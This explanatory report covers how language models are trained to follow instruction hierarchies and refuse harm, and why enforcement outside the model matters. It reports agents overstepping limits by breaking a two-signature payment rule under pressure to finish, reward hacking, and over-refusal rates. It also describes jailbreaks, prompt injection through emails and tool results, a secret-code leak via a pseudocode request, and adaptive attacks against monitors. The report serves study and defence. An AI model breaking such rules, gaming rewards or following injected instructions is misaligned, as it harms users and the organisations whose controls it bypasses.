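# Fine-tuning language models to follow rules and refuse harmful requests, and the case for enforcement outside the model

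## How models are trained to obey, and what "reliably" could mean

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Companies that build products on such models want them to follow written rules, such as "discuss only our software" or "never reveal this password", and to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. The usual way to get this behaviour is fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses ordinary software to check its output before it takes effect. Many systems do both. How far a system can rely on fine-tuning depends on what the training does to the model and on what people mean by "reliable".

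### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but doesn't consistently answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. A web page could plausibly continue that way, but this doesn't help the person who asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced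 OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training methods the company later used for ChatGPT.

Supervised fine-tuning closes much of the gap. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer of the kind they want, and train the model to imitate those answers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that whole answer. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is then, in the notation of Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*,

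$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

The sum on the right has one term for each token $y_i$ in the answer. The model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. A token the model gave probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds about 0.1, so the loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. As Lambert points out, this is the same loss used in pretraining, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. Developers train refusals the same way, by including some harmful requests in the dataset and giving each a polite refusal as its example answer.

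Fine-tuning datasets can be small compared with the text on the web. InstructGPT's had about 13,000 prompts, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training shows a model both better and worse answers, whereas imitation shows it only good ones. For each prompt, a person or another model compares two answers and marks one as better ($y_w$) and the other as worse ($y_l$).

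In the older method, developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher.

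Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts $\theta$ towards the answers that scored well. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers need the penalty because the score only approximates what they want, and hard optimisation produces answers that score well but aren't what they want. Even using a program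 to score the answers does not remove the problem. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, reports one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

Ouyang and colleagues used this method to get a large improvement from the judgements of 40 contractors. Labellers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. The new model could still fail to follow an instruction, which is consistent with the 85% figure because that figure is an average.

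Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact best solution:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $\rho(y)$ for an answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss is then

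$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Reading it from the inside out:

- The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ compares the probability of the better answer now with its probability in the frozen copy. It starts at 1, where its logarithm is zero, and grows as training makes the answer more likely.
- The ratio $\rho(y_l)$ is the same comparison for the worse answer. The minus sign in front of it means that the loss falls when this answer becomes less likely.
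- $\beta$ scales the gap between the two. With a small $\beta$ the probabilities must move a long way before the loss drops much, so the model drifts further from the frozen copy.
- $-\log\sigma$ turns the gap into a penalty, which is 0.69 when nothing has changed and shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss also falls to 0.63 if the better answer drops to half its old probability and the worse one to an eighth, because the ratio between them changes by the same factor of four. Lambert describes this second pattern as a core issue with DPO. Both probabilities often fall, the worse answer's by more, and the lost probability may go to answers outside the pair. When the better answer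 to a harmful request is a refusal, the loss puts no limit on what those other answers contain.

Current recipes combine these methods. The models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a fixed program replaces the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps the reward model and skips DPO, so that the model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from a fixed set of old ones. DPO has many variants, but when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned a set of them with equal care, each did about as well as the original or worse.

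### Probabilities, not instructions to a processor

All of these training methods produce a very long list of numbers that determines the probability of each next token. The list contains no instruction such as "if the user asks for the password, decline" that a processor could execute.

For *IH-Challenge*, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) paired each stated rule with a short Python program that checks whether an answer follows it. The program is a rule in the full sense, because a computer runs it and the answer passes or fails. But the program runs during training, and the developer then deploys the model, whose probabilities have shifted towards answers that used to pass. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that the priority models give to a developer's instructions is "not directly programmed but learned" and so remains open to accidental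 error and manipulation.

The formula for the best solution shows that the gap would remain even with perfect training. Suppose that for some harmful request the frozen copy refuses 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, that the reward model scores refusal one point higher than compliance, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Perfect training multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^{-10}$, to about one in two million, and no finite score can reduce them to zero. The result also depends on the score being right. If an odd phrasing makes the reward model score compliance one point higher instead, the same arithmetic gives compliance a probability of 99.6%.

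Learned behaviour still has an advantage over code because it can extend to cases that a programmer did not foresee. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Such generalisation is useful against harms that nobody thought to list, but nobody can tell from the training data how far it will extend.

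### What surrounds the model

Most people use language models through products. A product's developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's messages. It may set a tone, supply today's date or lay down rules. Software then joins the system prompt and the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show who wrote which part. The model therefore receives the developer's rule and the user's attempt to get around it in the same sequence. If the model gives the rule more weight, that is because the model's developers trained it to follow an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy.

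Many products also let the model act through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output, for instance the name of a function and the values to give it. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the token sequence, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that uses tools this way, often over many rounds, to send mail, run code or move money. Because the model still only produces text and a separate program carries out the actions, other software can check or block a request before it is carried out.

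Two kinds of attack matter throughout this report. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it on a user's behalf may follow them. The user is often the victim. For example, someone might ask an agent to summarize their inbox, where a stranger's email contains instructions to forward all the other messages.

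### Obeying a rule and refusing a harm

Training is supposed to produce two behaviors that are easy to confuse: rule compliance, which means acting within a stated rule, and refusal, which means declining a request because answering it would cause harm.

Mu and colleagues give a clear example of rule compliance. A system prompt restricts an assistant to writing sales emails, and a user asks it for a letter to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the letter anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined, explaining that it was there to help with sales emails. The letter would hurt nobody, and GPT-4o didn't cite harm as a reason for declining, so its reply counts as rule compliance and not as refusal.

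In a pure case of refusal, a user asks a general assistant with no system prompt for a program to steal a neighbour's banking password. No one has stated a rule, so the model's refusal must come from training on what harm looks like.

Suppose a pharmacy's system prompt forbids its assistant to discuss dangerous doses, and a customer asks how many tablets of a common painkiller would be too many. The customer may be a careful parent or may be in danger. Declining obeys the pharmacy and also avoids a possible harm, so someone who sees only the reply cannot tell whether it came from training to follow rules or training to refuse harmful requests. Without the rule, only the possible harm would be a reason to decline. A plain answer with a warning might then be the best reply, and declining might be over-refusal, the rejection of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

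In practice, a stated rule gives a checker something to test. "The output must be valid JSON" (a standard data format) and "never print this PIN" both have yes-or-no tests. There is usually no such test for whether a response is harmful. Guo and colleagues built their dataset from rules that a program can grade, and left out jailbreaks because no short program can settle whether an answer to one is acceptable.

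### Three things "reliable" can mean

In the weakest sense of "reliable", a reliable model has a high average success rate on ordinary inputs. Developers draw a sample of typical requests, count how often the model does the right thing, and report a percentage. This is the natural measure of quality for a writing assistant. It describes the sampled requests and others like them.

In a more demanding sense, "reliably" means even against an adaptive attacker, who sees how the defence responds and revises the attack. This is measured by the attack success rate, where lower is better. The attacker searches for an unusual request that works instead of sampling typical ones.

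The strongest sense of "reliably" is a guarantee that a stated bad event cannot happen for any input, given listed assumptions. Support for a guarantee has to come from an argument about how the system works. A test pass rate cannot prove it, even after a million tests without a failure, because a single counterexample among the untested inputs would refute it.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A company's email agent has one rule, never to send a message outside the company. Staff use it for 10,000 ordinary tasks. Then 50 hired testers each get up to 100 attempts to make it break the rule, and they may change their approach after every reply.

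| Meaning of "reliable" | Standard the company sets | Invented result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average success on ordinary inputs | Rule kept in at least 99.5% of tasks | Kept in 9,990 of 10,000 (99.9%) | Yes |
| Low success for an adaptive attacker | At most 5% of testers get a message out | 31 of 50 testers do (62%) | No |
| Guarantee over all inputs | No input leads to an outside message | 41 breaches on record | No |

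The top row accurately shows that the agent keeps the rule in 999 out of 1,000 tasks, but that rate does not predict the figure in the row below. If each tester had sent 100 ordinary requests, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failure, about 10% of testers would have got a message out. Instead, 62% did, because they learned from each failed attempt.

Published figures show a similar but smaller gap. After training GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow higher-priority instructions, Guo and colleagues measured an average success rate of 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the model kept to its instructions 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. Several of the 16 benchmarks also contain attacks, so the comparison does not cleanly separate ordinary inputs from hostile ones. Still, training helped more against adaptive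 attacks, where the model had been weaker, and narrowed the gap from about 20 points to about 6. The trained model still failed in nearly 12% of the adaptive cases, so training did not guarantee that it would follow its instructions.

A guarantee for the email agent would require something different, such as a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the mail server that discard any message with an outside address. The claim "no message leaves the company" would then depend on assumptions that an engineer can list and inspect, rather than on the model's output. The code must have no bug, the list of company addresses must be correct, and the agent must have no other route to the network. The claim is also narrow, because the same code would let through a cruel or false message to a colleague. Whether the agent writes such a message still depends on its training.

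## Following stated rules: what training achieves

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority that models learn for conflicting instructions. In the original version, according to Guo and colleagues, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool messages, which contain the output of search engines and other programs. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user.

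### Settling a conflict

Guo and colleagues state the hierarchy as an operation on sets of responses. Start with $R_0$, which contains everything the model could answer, and work down from the highest-priority role. If $A_i$ contains the answers that role $i$ permits, the answers still open after that role are

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap A_i \ \text{ if the two sets overlap, and } \ R_i = R_{i-1} \ \text{ if they do not.}$$

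A lower-priority instruction therefore narrows the choice of responses if doing so leaves at least one, and otherwise has no effect.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, the developer message requires valid JSON, and the user asks for the PIN. After the system message, $R_1$ contains every response without the PIN. Some of those are valid JSON, so $R_2$ contains only those. The user's message allows only responses that contain the PIN, and $R_2$ has none, so $R_3 = R_2$ and the model should decline in valid JSON.

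Applying the formula still takes judgement. If the user had asked for the PIN and also for a reply in French, a literal reading of the formula would discard both requests, because it treats everything a role asks for as one set. A sensible model would refuse to give the PIN, and would do so in French. Guo and colleagues' description in words gives that result because it drops only the conflicting instructions, but the model must then work out where one instruction ends and the next begins.

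The model also has to work out what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. The user's inbox contains an email from an outsider who asks when the next model will come out. That email is just material to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it becomes a request that conflicts with the system prompt if the user wants the assistant to answer them. The email is identical in both cases, so no filter that looks at the email alone could tell them apart.

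Early tests found that most models handled conflicting instructions badly. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on the same tasks in three forms: all the instructions in a single user message, instructions spread over several levels but in agreement, and a lower-level instruction that contradicted a higher one. GPT-4o scored 91.9%, 91.0% and 70.0% respectively. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 92.3%, 78.8% and 14.0%, and no open model scored above 48% on the conflicts. Since these models could do the tasks when nothing conflicted, the drop came mostly from their failure to prioritise the higher-level instruction. Some failures were mild, because the scoring also penalised models that followed both instructions or asked which to follow.

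Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead to OpenAI's training on the hierarchy, but that training can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o mini went through the same kind of training, according to Mu and colleagues, and it scored 44.3% on the conflicts.

### Better examples, and comparisons

Public training data at the time contained few realistic system prompts. One popular dataset used generic prompts that contained little more than a statement that the model was an AI assistant with a task to do. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 prompts that people had written for working assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat, a free service. For each prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that fit the rules and about five that conflicted with them. GPT-4o then answered all 18,497 messages, with access to tools such as web search. Those answers became the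 supervised half of the RealGuardrails dataset.

The other half consists of 9,968 comparisons for preference training. Each comparison uses GPT-4o's answer as the better one. For the worse one, Claude picked the worst of three attempts by Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model that breaks system prompts more often.

To test how much the data mattered, Mu and colleagues fine-tuned small base models on two supervised datasets of about 150,000 examples each, one with generic system prompts and one that included RealGuardrails. Training on the RealGuardrails dataset gave modest but consistent gains. Adding DPO, which trains on comparisons between responses, gave much larger gains on several tests. When they applied both steps to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned, it outperformed GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used. They suggest that comparisons work well here because most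 of these rules clearly separate right responses from wrong ones.

They also tested the model as an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain prompt injections. The ranges in the table are their uncertainty intervals.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | User tasks completed under attack | Injected tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 24.85% (20.61–29.70) | 4.24% (2.42–6.67) |
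| With better supervised data | 31.82% (26.97–36.97) | 0.91% (0.30–2.42) |
| With DPO as well | 28.18% (23.33–33.33) | 0.00% |

The zero may overstate how well the model resists attacks. The percentages fit a test of 330 cases, with 14, 3 and 0 successful attacks, so the last improvement would be a difference of only three cases. Mu and colleagues used only the easiest tasks, and the attacks did not adapt to the model. The untrained model completed only a quarter of its users' tasks, and an agent that struggles with those tasks may fail at the attacker's for the same reason. The intervals for completed user tasks overlap, so it is unclear whether DPO made the model less useful.

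The paper's worst result came from a simpler test. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring specific text under a specific condition. The user messages triggered the rules without contradicting them or trying to trick the model. Five models handled a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates all approached zero as the number rose to 20. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did particularly well among them. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result applies to models of that time and is not a current limit. It mattered for products then, since the real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 rules on average.

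Another approach changes how the model is shown which messages take priority. Normally only the markers between messages show who wrote what. Mu and colleagues tried adding a learned signal to every token to identify its source. This helped a little on some tests, hurt on others, and brought no clear gain against hostile messages. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that the signal weakens as it passes through the network, so they added it again at every layer. On three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, prompt injections automatically optimised using the model's own parameters succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with earlier methods. A clearer signal helps the model tell the sources apart, but how it uses that information still depends on training.

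### Training against an attacker

RealGuardrails is a fixed collection of conflicts, whereas IH-Challenge, the March 2026 OpenAI dataset whose average results appeared in the previous section, uses a program to write new conflicts while the model trains. Guo and colleagues start from task skeletons, each with a high-priority rule, a Python program that checks whether a response follows it, and a blank space for a lower-priority message. A language model drafts the skeletons along with sample responses that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues keep a skeleton only if its checker sorts the samples correctly, then review the remaining skeletons by hand.

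The rules are deliberately easy to follow, for example "You must include the word 'kiwi'" or "Output must be valid JSON". If the tasks were hard, a low score could mean that the model couldn't do the task rather than that it failed to follow the hierarchy. An attacker could also win by making the task harder, for instance by asking the model to count thousands of words instead of a few.

Training then repeats these steps:

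1. A second language model, the attacker, reads the rule and writes a message intended to make the model in training break it. The attacker has no safety training of its own.
2. Software puts the message into the blank space, runs the model in training, and reports the checker's verdict to the attacker.
3. The attacker revises the message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. The model in training answers the final message several times. The checker grades each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the passing answers more probable.

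Although the attacker's parameters never change, its messages get harder to resist during training because it revises them against a model that keeps improving.

A model trained this way could learn to pass by refusing everything. For example, it could protect every password by refusing to answer any question that mentions one. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as questions about a password that the system message says is not confidential, and counted refusals of these requests as failures. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

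The full training raised scores by an average of ten points across 16 benchmarks, but the gains were uneven. On TensorTrust, a set of attacks from an online game about guarding a password, the score rose from 76% to 91% when the rule was in the developer message. On OpenAI's internal set of conversations where system and developer messages conflict, the score stayed at 86%. Many of the 16 benchmarks use rules that no short program could check, so training on simple rules carried over to more complicated ones.

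The training also helped with harmful requests, although it included no jailbreaks. When Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system prompt, the trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini, and remained about as helpful. Their explanation is that the policy turns a harmful request into a conflict between a user message and a system message, which the model has practised resolving. Training on the hierarchy may therefore provide some of the benefit of refusal training when a developer can write the harm down as a rule.

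The training had small drawbacks. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on questions resembling real ChatGPT use fell from 71% to 66%. A measure of how much users like the style of the answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. For a company that sells a chat assistant, those losses could matter as much as the gain in robustness.

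### A perfect score and an 11.7% failure rate

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models by hand. Each worker took on ten assignments, each pairing one system with one type of rule, and could revise their attacks after every reply. Everyone who succeeded against a given pairing split a bounty, usually $510, so workers earned the most for pairings that few others could break.

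| System | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor is the same trained model run a second time. It reads the conversation and the draft answer and checks whether the answer respects the hierarchy. If it flags the answer, the attack fails. Training reduced the number of broken tasks from about 98 to 31. Adding the monitor reduced it further to 19, but that second drop could partly be chance.

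On a fixed set of prompt injections, the trained model scored 100%, up from 44%. Both this score and the 11.7% are accurate, because they measure different things. The fixed set contains attacks that OpenAI had already generated, and the model resists all of them. A human attacker can see that an approach has failed and try something else. The workers averaged 52 attempts per task, and a single success broke the task, so a 0.4% success rate per attempt became 11.7% per task. Once a model scores 100% on a fixed test, that test can't measure further improvement or show how much is still needed.

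The two tests also differ in content, since the fixed set hides malicious instructions in tool results while the workers attacked simple rules through user messages. Persistence therefore doesn't explain the whole gap. In an experiment that better isolates its effect, Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacks rarely succeeded at first but did so more and more often as the attacker trained. With the monitor in place, the attacker improved much more slowly.

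### Following a company policy every time

Most customers are not attackers, so a company also needs to know whether its agent follows policy when people behave normally. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this for shops and airlines. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and a language model plays the customer. In one case, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids changes to such tickets, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome.

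The customer's wording varies from run to run and so do the agent's choices, which means that an agent may succeed once and fail the next time on the same task. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that all $k$ independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent has tried a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

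Pass^$k$ is the share of possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 trials, it is 75% for $k=1$, 21% for $k=4$ and zero for $k=8$. The measure distinguishes agents that would score the same on an ordinary average. An agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the others has a pass^8 of 50%, while one with a 50% chance of completing each task on any trial has a pass^8 of 0.4%.

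GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single trial in 2024, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Newer tests use longer policies and newer models. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules of an invented bank into 698 documents that the agent must search. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 tasks in areas such as hotel bookings, insurance claims and internal IT support, with policies of up to 3,684 words.

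| Test | Model | One trial | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop tasks (2024) | GPT-4o | about 61% | about 25% of 8 |
| τ-Knowledge (March 2026) | Best result for any model | 25.52% | 13.40% of 4 |
| Li and colleagues (August 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% of 20 |
| Li and colleagues (August 2026) | Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% of 20 |
| Li and colleagues (August 2026) | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% of 20 |

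(The last column gives the share of tasks on which every one of the stated number of trials succeeds.)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a 66.50% success rate overall, but it consistently completed nearly half of the tasks, succeeding in all 20 trials. It would almost never have done this if each task had the same 66.5% chance of success on every run, so its failures are concentrated in the remaining tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but only 10.93% every time, so its results varied from run to run on more than three-quarters of the tasks.

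None of these figures measures rule compliance alone. Li and colleagues classified 96.4% of Opus 5's failures as problems with tools, such as not recovering from an error message or a failed lookup, and 2.0% as incorrect changes to records. An agent that gives up after an error fails the customer but may not have broken a rule. In the bank test, even when Shi and colleagues gave models the necessary documents directly, the best one completed only 39.69% of tasks, so finding them wasn't the only obstacle.

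The scoring can also pass an agent that breaks the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, as the policy requires, and still pass because the database ends up correct. Princeton's *Benchmark* leaderboard retains only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, after those with faulty answer keys, unclear descriptions or impossible requests were removed. In a few tasks, the outcome marked as correct violated the policy.

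### Rules that agents read and then break

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) counts broken rules separately from unfinished work. In each of its 97 workplace scenarios, an agent cannot finish the job without breaking a rule. In one, the company's finance rules require two people to sign off each payment. The agent can see in the payment tool that only one has done so, and the person who could give the second sign-off is away. The agent should do the rest of the work, then stop and report back. Software detects violations by checking whether the protected item has changed, so clumsy tool use doesn't count as a violation.

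The experiment varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was under pressure to finish. The rule was either in the user's instructions or only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In the pressure condition, the agent was told to keep going until the job was done, and if it stopped early, up to six automatic messages told it to continue. The table shows how often 12 open models broke the rule on average.

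| | Rule stated by the user | Rule in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had another model read a sample of these runs, and in 89% of the sample the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The most common reason agents gave was the user's goal. Often the agent tried the normal route, found it blocked, and took an emergency option whose conditions it did not meet.

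The instruction hierarchy, read literally, would support this choice, because a document the agent opens arrives as a tool result, which has the lowest priority, and the user's request to finish the job outranks it. But the user in these scenarios has no authority to waive the second signature. The hierarchy ranks messages by the channel they arrive through, which in a workplace may have little to do with the authority behind a rule. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results protects it from prompt injection but could also teach it to discount legitimate rules found there. Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation, though it fits the gap they found between the two columns.

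The averages conceal large differences between models. Under pressure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of cases and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. Without pressure, six of the models broke them in 50% to 66% of cases and the other six in at most 6.2%. Current models can therefore have low rates, and the difference is probably due to how developers built the better six. Some of these six still broke the rules more often under pressure, with DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rising from 5.7% to 14.4%. The study covered only open models, so it doesn't show the rates for Claude or OpenAI's closed models.

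### Which step goes wrong

To follow a rule that conflicts with another instruction, a model has to find the relevant instructions, decide which one wins, and write an answer that follows that decision. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used the written reasoning of three models to find which of these steps failed first. They took conflicts from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight rounds of unrelated conversation between the system's rule and the user's conflicting request. A program checked whether the final answer followed the rule. When it didn't, another model read the reasoning and identified the first step that failed. Written reasoning isn't a perfect record of what a model computes, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it as evidence rather than proof.

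Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer, but no single step accounted for them. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly made the wrong decision when the two instructions were close together. With more conversation in between, its reasoning increasingly left out the system's rule. On rules about protecting secrets, the same model usually found the rule but ranked it incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on those rules mainly at the last step, after reaching the right decision.

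Kariyappa and Suh give an example of that last kind of failure. A system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the secret code must not appear in the answer, but then included it in the pseudocode.

The agents that Lee and colleagues studied mostly failed at the middle step, if the agents' notes are a fair guide. They wrote the rule down and then put the user's goal first. Longer prompts or reminders to read the document would do little for such an agent, but both might help a model that has forgotten a rule from 20 messages earlier.

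Models are often better at spotting a conflict between instructions than at handling it. In a small experiment by Kariyappa and Suh, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one round of unrelated conversation, and never after eight rounds. Yet when asked directly whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was right almost every time, even in the longest conversations.

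They used this ability to build two monitors, which both run the same model a second time. One looks for conflicts in the input while the main answer is in progress, and if it finds any, the model starts again with a warning in its context. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The better monitor cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% across three models. On requests without a conflict, the input monitor increased response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

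The gains were smaller against attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The input monitor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had detected the conflict, so the model broke the rule despite having a warning in its context. Software that withheld the answer whenever the monitor flagged a conflict would have stopped nearly all of those attacks, but it would also have withheld every harmless answer that the monitor flagged by mistake.

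## Refusing harmful requests: what training achieves and what it costs

When no stated rule covers a request, a model has to judge from the request alone whether an answer would cause harm, and many harmless requests look much like harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" A small model they had trained on ordinary refusals turned down both, and advised the second user to be careful with balloons.

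A test made up only of harmful requests can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore also test harmless requests and count how many the model refuses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a widely used set of 450 prompts, some harmless but dangerous-sounding and others similar but unsafe. The lab now lists the set as saturated, so it no longer separates the best models.

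### One threshold, two error rates

Suppose a model scores each request for how harmful it looks and refuses when the score reaches a threshold. Out of 10,000 requests that mention explosives, 100 are harmful. The scores of the harmless requests form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of the harmful requests form a bell curve of the same width centred on 3. The curves overlap, so a few requests from chemistry students score higher than a few from bomb-makers, and no threshold separates all the harmful requests from all the harmless ones.

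| Invented model | Threshold | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | none | 0 | 9,900 |
| Curves 3 apart | 1 | 2 | 1,571 |
| Curves 3 apart | 1.5 | 7 | 661 |
| Curves 3 apart | 2 | 16 | 225 |
| Curves 4 apart | 2 | 2 | 225 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 prevents 14 harmful answers but turns away another 1,346 harmless users. At the stricter setting, 94% of refusals go to harmless users, because harmless requests are so much more common. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, whereas a model that distinguishes the two groups better, with the curves 4 apart, can achieve the low figure in both columns.

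Developers don't set a language model's threshold directly, but the training reward implies one. Say that answering a harmless request earns 1 point, answering a harmful one costs $c$ points, and refusing earns nothing. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, an answer is worth $(1-p) - cp$ on average, which beats refusing only when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

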